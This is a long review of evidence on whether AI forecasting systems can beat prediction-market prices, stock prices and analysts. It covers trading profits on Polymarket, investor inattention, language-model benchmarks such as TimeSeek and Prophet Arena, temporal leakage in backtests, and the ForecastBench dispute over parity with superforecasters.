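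Most prediction-market traders lose money. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes an analysis of 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits. Their trades predicted outcomes and accounted for most of the prices' accuracy, and their profits came from the majority's losses.

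Some of the gains may go to makers, who post offers and wait, at the expense of takers, who accept them. A maker can sell longshots to enthusiastic bettors and also collect the spread. On Polymarket, the top 1% of maker accounts handled 84% of maker volume, according to Qin and Yang. An AI forecaster would have to compete with these accounts to make money there, so being better informed than the average bettor isn't enough.

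### Are little-watched markets easier to beat?

The break-even rule implies that prices should be least accurate in thin markets, where research cannot pay for itself. Asterisk similarly says that both theory and practice show that more bettors make markets more accurate.

But Qin and Yang found that Polymarket markets with wider spreads, usually a sign of thin trading, were more accurate, as measured by Brier score. They suggest that niche markets attract informed specialists, while casual bettors go to the popular ones. A model in *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (Xi, Moallemi and colleagues, 2026) shows how specialists could widen the spread. A market maker loses money to traders who already know the answer and has to recover it from everyone else. If one trader in ten is informed and the price is 50 cents, the market maker breaks even by buying at 45 and selling at 55. With no informed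 traders, the spread would be zero. A wide spread can therefore be a sign of informed trading rather than a lack of interest.

One problem with this explanation comes from Qin and Yang's measure of how one-sided the trading was, which is another common sign of informed traders. Specialists should have made markets with more one-sided trading more accurate, but those markets had higher (worse) Brier scores.

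The other problem is that some questions are easier than others. Cryptocurrency markets have the narrowest spreads, and many of their questions are close to coin tosses. In Le's Polymarket data, 44% of cryptocurrency contracts paid out, compared with 31% of political ones. A forecaster who knew only those two rates would get Brier scores of 0.247 on cryptocurrency and 0.213 on politics. Wide spreads would then go with low Brier scores even if no specialist had ever traded. The relationship would support the specialist explanation only if it held among questions of similar difficulty.

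Trading volume is also a poor guide to calibration. The median political market on Kalshi had 127 trades, the most of any subject, yet political markets were the worst calibrated. Cryptocurrency markets had a median of 35 trades and were among the best calibrated.

A small exchange can also be well calibrated. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) reports an average calibration error of less than one percentage point on Hypermind's 1,141 resolved questions. This is the company's own report, and the questions were not thinly traded. They averaged nearly 900 trades each, while the median market on Kalshi had 47.

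The evidence on early prices is mixed. The *PNAS* study found good calibration after a quarter of a contract's life, and *The knowability of the future*, a preprint that also covers about a million contracts on four platforms, reports that prices become well calibrated while information is still scarce. The prices Le studied were clearly too cautious more than a month before the close. These results are compatible, because a two-week contract is never a month from its close. The temperature markets Crosier studied beat the official forecast after only an hour. Being new therefore weakens a market's prices less when traders have already priced hundreds of similar markets.

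A better test would change a market's liquidity without changing its questions. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) proposes using the fact that exchanges start paying traders to post offers on different dates for different markets. Dalen expects these payments to lower trading costs more than they improve forecasts, but has tried the method only on simulated data.

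The large price records are least informative about markets that hardly anyone trades. Le leaves out markets with fewer than ten trades and counts each trade separately, so one popular election can outweigh thousands of obscure contracts. If the break-even rule is right, the largest errors are in those contracts, where an AI forecaster could often beat the price but would earn only a few dollars each time.

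## What stock-market studies show about neglected information and machine analysts

Stock exchanges have much longer price records than prediction markets, and these records cover hundreds of thousands of company announcements with known dates. Researchers can use them to check whether prices respond late to public information that investors had some reason to overlook. Where prices respond late, an AI forecaster that reads the information promptly could beat the market.

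The usual test is a long–short portfolio. Researchers calculate what a trader would have earned by buying the shares that the information suggests will do well and short selling those it suggests will do badly. Short selling means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, so the trader profits if the price falls. Market-wide rises and falls largely cancel out between the two groups. The returns are often small, so researchers report them in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

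### News on Fridays and busy days

When a company's earnings surprise investors, its share price moves sharply and then tends to drift in the same direction for weeks. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, tested whether more of this response came late when companies announced on a Friday, with the weekend about to distract investors. They used 143,583 announcements by American companies from 1995 to mid-2006, including 8,166 on Fridays. They measured the surprise as the gap between actual earnings and the median analyst forecast, divided by the share price.

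*Driven to Distraction* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2007) looked at a different distraction, the number of other companies announcing earnings on the same day. Between 1995 and 2004, the median day had 71 announcements, and one day in ten had about 290 or more. The table shows how much better shares did after the best earnings surprises than after the worst.

| Day of announcement | Gap in the first two days | Further gap over about three months | Share of the response that came late |
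|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 6.6% | 5.1% | 44% |
| Friday | 5.7% | 9.8% | 63% |
| Quietest days | 7.1% | 2.8% | 28% |
| Busiest days | 5.7% | 7.4% | 57% |

The last column divides the later gap by the sum of the two. On busy days, the first response was smaller and the later drift was larger. This fits distraction better than the idea that busy-day announcements contained less information, which should have made both smaller. Hirshleifer and colleagues also found that announcements from unrelated industries distracted investors more than those from the same industry. A portfolio that traded on the drift earned 1.64% a month after busy days, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.77% after quiet ones.

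The Friday result is less reliable. A portfolio that bought the Friday drift and sold the drift from other days earned 3.84% a month, but it held only 15 Friday shares on average, and DellaVigna and Pollet themselves thought the figure implausibly large. *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (Vedrashko, 2016) describes work with Michaely and Rubin that attributes the weak first response to the kind of company that announces on Fridays. Companies that had made at least one Friday announcement got a weaker response on every day of the week. Among these companies, the response was no different on Fridays than on other days.

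Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, treat American earnings announcements as an exception to that correction but find no Friday effect in Australia. Evening releases may explain part of the American effect. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, find that companies release their worst earnings news on Friday evenings and that prices drift most after those announcements.

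Direct measures of attention support the busy-day result. IR Magazine's *Friday* (2014) describes research in which announcements on busy days and after trading hours drew fewer news stories and fewer downloads from the regulator's website. Simmons's *Don't File on Friday* (2014) reports that announcing on a Friday did not in itself help companies hide bad earnings. The busy-day result is more relevant to AI forecasters than the Friday one, because a program can read 290 earnings reports in a day, far more than an analyst can.

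### Changes buried in long reports

American companies also file long annual reports and copy most of the text from the previous year's report. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) tested whether investors notice when the wording changes. They compared every annual and quarterly report from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report from a year earlier, using four measures of similarity. One, cosine similarity, compares how often each word appears in two texts. "We expect demand to increase" scores 0.91 against the same sentence with "worldwide" added, and 0.40 against "We expect weakness in sales".

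A portfolio that bought the shares of companies with the fewest changes and sold short those with the most earned 34 to 58 basis points a month. A portfolio based only on changes to the section on risks earned 188 basis points a month. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, which helps explain why companies that made more changes had lower returns on average.

Baxter, a maker of medical products, is their main example. In its 2009 report, filed on 23 February 2010, Baxter mentioned the US drug regulator 71% more often than in the previous one and its Colleague infusion pump 182% more often. It also warned of "substantial" further charges related to the pump, after warning only of "additional" ones the year before. The share price did not react. Two months later, the *New York Times* reported that the regulator was tightening its rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter had to recall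 its own. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

Unlike earnings surprises, these changes produced no detectable initial response. Annual reports had become about six times longer over the period, and Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that investors download the average company's report only 28 times immediately after it appears. The pattern was weaker when more investors had downloaded both the new report and the previous year's, and when the new report's text drew comparisons with the year before. Both findings suggest that investors missed the changes because they hadn't compared the two documents.

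Information can therefore go unnoticed even at companies that many people follow. The companies that changed their reports most had an average market value of $3.5 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for those that changed least. The equivalent in prediction markets would be a popular contract whose traders all read the headlines but not the resolution rules or a long official document. An AI forecaster might beat the price of such a contract despite heavy trading. But finding textual changes does not take much intelligence. One of the four measures of change worked like Microsoft Word's track changes feature, so any trader could have copied the strategy once the research was public.

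### What survives publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 published predictors of share returns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* After the original data ended but before publication, average returns from trading on these predictors were 26% lower than in the original studies. After publication, they were 58% lower. The 26% fall is an upper estimate of how much of the original returns came from luck and from searching through many possible patterns. The rest of the fall probably came from traders acting on the published research. With a 58% fall, a strategy that earned 50 basis points a month in the original study would earn about 21 after publication.

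Trading strategies published more recently seem to fade more. *Academic Papers*, a page by the asset manager CFM, summarises a study that measured this with the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the interest rate divided by its volatility. The share of the Sharpe ratio lost after the original study rose by five percentage points with each later year of publication. Faster copying could explain this, but so could researchers trying more combinations until one happened to work.

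Some patterns may never have existed. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) cites two studies in which many published predictors failed replication or stricter statistical tests. It also cites a later study by Jensen and colleagues, in which most predictors held up once the evidence was pooled properly. The recent evidence on *Lazy Prices* is thin. Sun, writing for a student trading group at UC San Diego, reports that a version of the strategy beat an American index fund from January 2020 to June 2026, after adjusting for risk. That comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the textual changes and how much from other differences between the portfolio and the index.

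A return that persists may also be a reward for risk. Shares that tend to fall in recessions have to offer higher average returns, or few people would hold them. An investor who buys them can beat the market average without knowing anything that other investors don't. Researchers adjust for this with a model of the returns investors should demand for each kind of risk, so any return left over can mean either that the shares were mispriced or that the model was wrong. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem. Risk doesn't easily explain the *Lazy Prices* result, because the companies that rewrote their reports would have to be the safer ones, but rewriting predicted lower profits and even bankruptcy.

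### A machine against thousands of analysts

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the closest existing study of where machines and people each forecast better. It uses 948,054 price targets, which are stock analysts' predictions of a company's share price a year ahead, from 11,341 analysts covering 6,190 companies. The researchers trained a combination of five machine-learning methods on company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company disclosures, but did not give it the analysts' forecasts. The machine made a forecast for the same company at the same time as each analyst.

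From 2001 to 2018, the machine was closer to the actual price than 54.5% of the analysts' targets, according to the researchers' article *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (IR Impact, 2023). The 2022 draft puts the figure at 55.9%. A long–short portfolio based on the machine's disagreements with the analysts earned abnormal returns of 8% to 14% a year. But the machine only matched analysts who had been in the more accurate half in each of the previous five years, a record held by fewer than one analyst in ten.

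Much of the machine's lead came from the analysts' optimism. Their median price target was 8% too high. Cao and colleagues trained a second model to predict each analyst's error, then subtracted the predicted error from the forecast. After this correction, the analysts beat the machine 48.2% of the time, up from 44.2%, which closed 69% of the gap to 50%. That probably overstates the role of bias, because the second model also used all the company data that the machine had, so it could have corrected for facts the analysts missed. The portfolio results suggest a more even split between bias and other causes, since about half of the return remained after the correction.

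The machine did best relative to analysts at companies that published a lot. The researchers measured this by the number of 8-K reports, which American companies must file after important events. People did better in several situations:

- **Small companies and thinly traded shares**, where less information is public and knowledge of the company or industry matters more.
- **Companies with many intangible assets**, such as patents and brands, which are hard to value from accounts.
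- **Companies with heavy debts or fast-changing competition**, where the past is a poor guide to what happens next.

"Star" analysts and those at large brokerages also did better against the machine. Analysts did better in later years too, perhaps because they had started to use similar tools. When new data such as satellite images of shops' car parks became available, analysts who covered the affected companies improved relative to the machine. The improvement was concentrated at brokerages that had hired people with AI skills.

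A hybrid that added the analysts' forecasts to the machine's data beat the machine alone 54.8% of the time, according to Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarises the version published in 2024. The analysts' forecasts therefore contained information missing from the machine's data, even though the machine beat the analysts on average, just as blending improved on the market price in the AIA Forecaster tests. The hybrid was most useful for preventing large mistakes, avoiding about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the machine's. An error counted as extreme if it was larger than nine in ten of the analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years.

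The 54.5% figure comes from comparisons with individual analysts, and an average of several analysts would be harder to beat. The study also predates the use of modern language models. Cao and colleagues say the machine struggled with distressed companies because it could not reason about unfamiliar situations. Today's models may be much better at that, but they still have no access to what an analyst learned from a conversation with a supplier.

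### Language models reading headlines

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) compared a language model with the market price. The study gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024 and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral news for the share price. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have read what happened next. In the market's first response to the headlines, a portfolio based on GPT-4's answers moved in the predicted direction on about 90% of days, but nobody could have profited from that because the price had already moved.

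Prices then drifted the same way for another day or two. Buying shares with good overnight news and shorting those with bad news earned an average of 34 basis points a day before costs. The drift was stronger in small companies and after bad news. Prices reflected earnings reports, partnerships and clinical-trial results almost at once, but responded slowly to company insiders' share dealings and to presentations at specialist conferences. GPT-4 also had a large advantage over the weaker GPT-3.5 on those slow topics, capturing 13.8 basis points more drift for insider dealings and 20.4 more for healthcare conferences. Trading on most of the oldest and simplest models in the test lost money.

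Trading costs could easily wipe out the profit. If the strategy replaces all its shares every day, it buys one group and later sells it, and shorts another group and later buys it back. Those are four trades for every dollar invested on each side, so the 34 basis points disappear once each trade costs more than 8.5 basis points. On a $10 share with a two-cent spread, each trade costs about 10 basis points. Small companies, whose drift was the largest, usually have wider spreads. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the drift.

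The strategy became less profitable during the test, a decline the researchers tentatively link to the spread of language models. The standard errors in the table are rough calculations that treat each day's return as independent.

| Period | Annualised Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

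The timing only partly fits. The largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. The later declines are small enough to be luck. Grossman and Stiglitz's theory predicts that cheap, widely available research will make prices more informative, but these figures are weak evidence that it has already happened.

GPT-4's signals worked best on small companies, where Cao and colleagues found that people had the advantage. Both findings can be true because Cao and colleagues compared a machine with analysts, while Lopez-Lira and Tang compared a model's reading of the news with the price. An analyst who covers a small company may understand it better than any machine, yet its share price may respond slowly to news because few traders are paying attention. This suggests that an AI forecaster could beat the price in a thin market well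 before it could beat the few experts who follow the subject.

The evidence on bad news is more mixed. Short selling is costly and risky, which may explain why bad headlines took longer to affect prices. Yet Hirshleifer and colleagues found that distraction delayed the response to good earnings news more than to bad news. And only the shares that Cao and colleagues' machine recommended buying earned significant excess returns.

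### How much of the profit is memory?

A language model trained on text about a company's collapse may rate an earlier headline as bad news for that reason. *DatedGPT* (2026) measures how much such hindsight adds to the returns of a trading strategy based on models' ratings of the news. It compares models trained from scratch on text up to a given year with models also trained on later text. With the instruction-tuned version of DatedGPT, the average return was 28.3 basis points without hindsight and 33.0 with it, so hindsight accounted for about 14% of the apparent profit. The share was about 9% for another model, PIT-4B, and 39% for a fine-tuned version of PIT-4B. Hindsight can therefore inflate these results considerably, but in all three cases most of the return remained without it.

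Testing a model on data from after its training does not help if the reported result also includes earlier years. Alpha Architect summarises a study that used a ChatGPT model to improve a momentum strategy, which buys shares that have recently risen. The researchers tried 512 combinations of settings on data from October 2019 to December 2023, then tested the chosen settings on January 2024 to March 2025, after the model's training data ended. But the reported rise in the Sharpe ratio, from 0.57 to 0.69, covers the whole period, more than three-quarters of which was used to choose the settings. The remaining fifteen months are too few to confirm an improvement that small.

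The newest models could have seen almost all the past data that researchers might test them on. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, every model came out after the main sample ended. The researchers therefore hid the companies' identities and measured how often the models could still guess them. They also preregistered a second test on news published after the models' release.

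## Controlled tests of language models against market prices

Prediction markets allow a more direct test than share prices do. Every contract resolves to yes or no, so researchers can pick any time while a market is open, ask a model for a probability, and later score its forecast and the market price against the outcome.

*TimeSeek*, published in April 2026, tested ten language models on 150 Kalshi markets, 30 from each of five subjects. The models forecast each market at five points: just after it opened, a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its life, and just before it closed. At each point, each model forecast once with web search and once without, which made 15,000 forecasts. The researchers withheld the market prices so that the models had to forecast independently.

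The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had an overall Brier skill score of −0.068 with search, slightly worse than the market. That score averages over large differences.

| Point in the market's life | Skill score | Market price | Skill score | Subject | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +0.167 | 40–60% | +0.301 | Sport | +0.294 |
| A quarter | +0.059 | 30–40% or 60–70% | +0.074 | Macroeconomics | +0.163 |
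| Half | −0.136 | 10–30% or 70–90% | −0.188 | Science and technology | −0.154 |
| Three-quarters | −0.165 | Below 10% or above 90% | −0.692 | Politics | −0.379 |
| Just before closing | −0.829 | | | Financial markets | −0.609 |

Other models showed a similar pattern but did worse overall. Four of the ten beat the market just after it opened, and none did just before it closed. Seven beat it on toss-ups, where the price was within ten points of 50%, but none beat it on questions about politics or financial markets.

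The result in politics is surprising, since Le found that Kalshi's political prices are too close to 50%. But language models' forecasts also tend to be too close to 50%. A model with as strong a bias as the market's cannot profit from the mispricing, even if it analyzes the politics well.

Search raised the ten models' average skill score by about 1.2 just before a market closed, but by only 0.06 just after it opened. It sometimes lowered scores. On politics, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search, scoring −0.005, but scored −0.484 with it.

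*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with nine smaller models and an archive of Reddit posts. The archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the models on 216 Polymarket markets, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. The posts helped mainly when Reddit users had already discussed what would decide the event, and they made the forecasts worse when users had only speculated.

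### How far to trust the scores

*TimeSeek* gives no confidence intervals. Each model's 750 forecasts come from only 150 markets, so they are far from independent. The results for each subject come from 30 markets.

Claude's lead on toss-ups is large enough to need an explanation. Prices near 50% have a Brier score of about 0.25, so a skill score of +0.301 means that Claude scored about 0.175. A forecaster would get that score by correctly sorting markets priced at 50 cents into those with a 77% chance and those with a 23% chance. Trading on this would earn about 27 cents a contract before costs, far more than the pricing errors in the large trading records.

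Luck alone probably doesn't explain this result. Claude's forecast differed from a toss-up price by more than 20 points in 68 cases, and Claude did better than the market in 55 of them (81%). Even if those cases amounted to only 20 independent ones, that rate would be 2.8 standard errors above 50%.

A more likely explanation is that some of the early prices carried little information. The study included only markets with at least $5,000 of trading, which excludes the thinnest markets, where the break-even rule predicts the largest errors. But that minimum counts trading over a market's whole life, and the median market had only $35,000 in total. A first-day price of 50 cents may mean that hardly anyone has traded yet.

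The markets also resolved to "no" 73% of the time. If 65% of the toss-ups did so, a forecaster who answered 35% every time would have had a skill score of about +0.09 without reading any of the questions.

When nearly every price is close to 0 or 100%, the skill score exaggerates the difference between the AI and the market because the market's Brier score is tiny. If 100 contracts trade at 2 cents and an AI gives each event a 7% chance, the skill score depends mostly on how many of the events happen.

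| Events that happen, out of 100 | Market's Brier score | AI's Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0049 | −11.25 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0135 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.0196 | 0.0221 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.0292 | 0.0307 | −0.05 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, and the AI is never behind by more than 0.005. Claude's score of −0.829 just before closing therefore shows that it lost to the market, but not by how much in absolute terms. Claude's Brier score would have been 0.091 if the market's was 0.05, but only 0.037 if the market's was 0.02. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size, because all ten models lost.

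The developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI forecasters can do now. The pattern across time and uncertainty may well still hold, though.

### How the future leaks into tests on the past

*TimeSeek* tested models on events that had already happened, so some of their success could have come from leakage, which is information from after the forecast date reaching the model. This can happen through training data, as in the stock-market studies, or through search results written or updated later.

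In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff date. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they used Google's date filter to search for pages from before the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major evidence from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One page was a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 and that its owners updated until 2023. Another was a 2016 article with a list of related stories beside it, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.

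The researchers then tested a model on 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. Using only pages without leaks, the model had a Brier score of 0.242, hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%. With the pages that had the strongest leaks, it scored 0.108. If 41% of the questions in a test leaked this badly and the others not at all, the average score would improve by about 0.055. That is more than three times the gap between the AIA Forecaster and the market on Alur and colleagues' 1,610 questions.

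A faint hint can do almost as much damage as the full answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull on the forecast. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome, the remaining error is (1 − *w*) times as large, so

Brier score with leakage = (1 − *w*)² × honest Brier score.

Suppose a model would forecast 60% without leaked information, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.16. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. By the same formula, a model whose leak-free forecasts only tied with the market would reach Claude's +0.301 on toss-ups if leakage moved each forecast 16% of the way to the outcome. A 9% move would be enough to reach the +0.167 just after opening.

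The design of *TimeSeek* rules out some of this. All its markets resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff any of the models' developers had stated, so the models should not have memorised the outcomes. Leaks through search are harder to rule out, because the researchers relied on date filtering. But search raised skill scores just after markets opened by only 0.06 overall, and lowered them for three models. The gain should have been far larger if search had often revealed the answer. Leaks seem more likely in macroeconomics, where search raised the average skill score by 0.96 and websites often update pages of economic statistics without changing the address. Search could also have helped legitimately there, by finding the latest figures available at the time.

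Information could also have leaked through training data that included news from after the forecast date. The median market ran for 89 days and the longest for 337. On the longest, even a model whose training ended in mid-2025 could have been trained on months of news that the first traders did not have. This might help explain how GPT-5.2, without any search, reached a skill score of +0.125 just after the markets opened.

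### Why the usual check fails

Researchers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect it was trained on the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can mislead. They scored five leading models on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model has the most information about the months just before its cutoff, and that information goes out of date.

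A better check compares the model with another whose training ended earlier, on the same questions. If both get worse over time at the same rate, stale knowledge is enough to explain the decline. Another check looks for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, where memorised outcomes would stop, because stale knowledge should raise errors gradually. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage at a cutoff among leading models. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the usual check would have flagged.

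The usual check for leakage, which compares scores on questions resolved before and after a model's training cutoff, can also miss it. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, from September 2026, four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on Polymarket questions that had resolved by the end of 2024. They did better, between 0.183 and 0.192, on questions that resolved from the end of June 2025. The later questions may have been easier, so the better scores don't rule out leakage. The study also uses the same dates for all four models, although the stated cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is January 2026, so its training data could include some of the later outcomes.

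This study allows no search, which avoids leaks from web pages. It compares the models only with the base rate, which scored 0.216 on the later questions, not with market prices. It found that newer Claude models did no better than older ones when relying on what they knew from training, but it does not show whether a newer model with search would do better against a market.

Ye and colleagues kept later information out of the search results by using a fixed archive and blocking every post from after the forecast date. But they introduced some hindsight by keeping only markets for which a model that knew the outcome judged that the archive contained strong evidence. This probably favoured markets on which Reddit users had been right, and so made reading Reddit look more useful than it would be on a random market.

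### Forecasts made before the event

The surest way to avoid leakage is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answer. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) do this in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* with Prophet Arena, a continuing test that adds 20 Kalshi events a day. Every model receives the same search results and current prices, so differences between models come from reasoning rather than search.

Over 1,367 events, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187 (lower is better), each with a margin of error of 0.006. This is a tie, and GPT-5 may have achieved it partly by copying the market price, which the models saw. A simple strategy of betting a dollar on each market according to GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents on average. About three-quarters of the events were sports events, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting in politics or economics.

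Several leading models were more accurate than the market well before an event resolved, but the market overtook them as the end approached. *TimeSeek* found the same pattern, and in this test no information from the future could leak to the models. The models had seen the market prices, so their early advantage came from moving away from them. Near the end, they tended to move away from prices that were right. When prices implied that an outcome was almost certain and it then happened, most models had given it a lower probability.

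Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster on live markets in August 2025, withholding prices and blocking the main prediction-market websites. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, where lower is better. Without search it scored 0.361, much worse than always forecasting 50%. Its lead over the market could easily be luck. But all 64 markets closed within 11 days of the first forecasts, so even a tie suggests that a strong system does not always fall far behind as a market nears its close.

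Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results in their larger tests on past events contained leaks. To check how much this mattered on ForecastBench, they changed every forecast that had several suspected leaks to 50%. The Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

| Test | Could outcomes leak from training data? | Could they leak from search? |
|---|---|---|
| *TimeSeek* | Unlikely, but later news could | Yes |
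| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | Yes, for some models | No search |
| Ye and colleagues | Unlikely | No, but hindsight affected the choice of markets |
| Alur and colleagues, past events | Unlikely | Yes, though apparently rarely |
| Alur and colleagues, live | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No |

### Choosing when to disagree

In selective forecasting, a forecaster answers only some questions and leaves the rest to the market. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), comparing one of the first competitive AI forecasters with the crowd forecasts on prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Their system used models several generations older than today's.

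| Questions answered | AI's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd forecast between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Early forecasts only | 0.185 | 0.161 |
| At least five relevant articles found | 0.175 | 0.143 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The AI beat the crowd only on questions where the crowd was uncertain. Neither forecasting early nor having plenty to read was enough. On those uncertain questions, both the AI and the crowd had Brier scores close to the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get, so neither could distinguish well between events that would happen and events that wouldn't. The AI's lead was also only 0.007, which could be due to later information leaking through its date-filtered search.

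In *TimeSeek*, Claude's success when it disagreed with the market also depended on how uncertain the price was, but much more strongly. When its forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points, Claude did better than the market 81% of the time on toss-ups, 65% of the time on prices between 30% and 40% or 60% and 70%, and only 20% of the time on prices below 10% or above 90%. Good reasons to disagree so much with a near-certain price are rare, so a model that does has usually missed something.

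One simple rule is to use the AI's forecast when the market price is between 30% and 70%, and the market price otherwise. This rule would have beaten the market in the data used to derive it, but it needs testing on new markets.

### Does mixing the AI with the market help?

Blending avoids the need to choose between the two forecasts. Let *M* be the market's Brier score, *A* the AI's, and *D* the average squared difference between their forecasts. A blend that puts weight *w* on the AI scores

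(1 − *w*)*M* + *wA* − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*.

The last term is the gain from combining forecasters who disagree. Giving the AI some weight improves on the market only if *A* − *M* is smaller than *D*, which means the AI has to disagree with the market by more than it trails the market. The best weight for the AI is ½[1 − (*A* − *M*)/*D*].

*ForecastGym* (2026), from November, is a newer test of four models. At the last forecast point, the best model scored 0.217 and the market 0.176, a skill score of −0.23. Over all points, the scores were 0.222 and 0.199, a skill score of −0.12, so including earlier forecasts again narrowed the gap. A blend that gave the four models' average 20% of the weight scored 0.179 at the last point, slightly worse than the market.

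The table compares these results with the AIA Forecaster's. The values of *D* and the best weights follow from the published scores.

| Test | Market, *M* | AI, *A* | AI's deficit, *A* − *M* | Disagreement, *D* | Best weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, 1,610 questions | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 33% |
| *ForecastGym*, all points | 0.199 | 0.224 | 0.025 | 0.026 | about 0 |
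| *ForecastGym*, last point | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.043 | 0.034 | 0 |

The AIA Forecaster often disagreed with the market but was only slightly less accurate, which is why combining its forecasts with market prices helped. In *ForecastGym*, the models were mostly wrong when they disagreed with the market. The AIA Forecaster's more elaborate design may explain part of the difference.

Alur and colleagues give the 33% an uncertainty range of 12% to 47%. Any leakage in their search would make the AI look more useful in the blend than it was. Leakage would not explain why the AI alone did worse than the market, since it can only have helped the AI.

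The system did better against less accurate prices. On 76 questions from the markets and platforms that ForecastBench uses, it scored 0.085 without the price, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. When given the price, it scored 0.075. In that set-up the model itself combines the price with its own forecast, and can give the price more weight on some questions than on others.

### Federal Reserve decisions

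Banks and investment funds trade heavily on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, so these are a much harder test than a new Kalshi market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* comparison of an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market, largely by using the market's forecasts. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the system "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it started from Polymarket and FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities.

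The newspaper reran past decisions and took precautions about training cutoffs. Any leakage of later information into the training data would have favoured the AI, so the finding that it had no lead is more convincing.

According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, the *Financial Times* found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. If that figure is right, even these prices contained errors that careful people could find from public information, and an AI that started from the price did not find them.

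The record is short because the Fed makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year. Good Judgment points to September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates, but a single cut cannot show that the superforecasters' estimate was better. If the market was at 92%, 100% was closer to the true chance only if that chance was above 96%.

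## ForecastBench and the dispute over parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which AI systems forecast events that have not happened yet, so no outcome can leak to them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, rejected the claim eight days later.

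### Two kinds of question

Every two weeks the institute issues 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public databases of armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia facts. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous 360 days. In Murphy's notation, the forecaster estimates

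P(*Y*(*r*) > *v* | data up to day *d*),

the chance that a series *Y* will be above a reference value *v* on a later date *r*, given the data available on day *d*. Each question has up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years ahead, and each deadline needs its own probability.

The other half are market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. They come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Only Polymarket uses real money, so ForecastBench's "market price" is often a play-money price or an aggregate of unpaid forecasts.

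The institute shows a starting value with each question. For a dataset question, this is a recent figure from the series. For a market question, it is the price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

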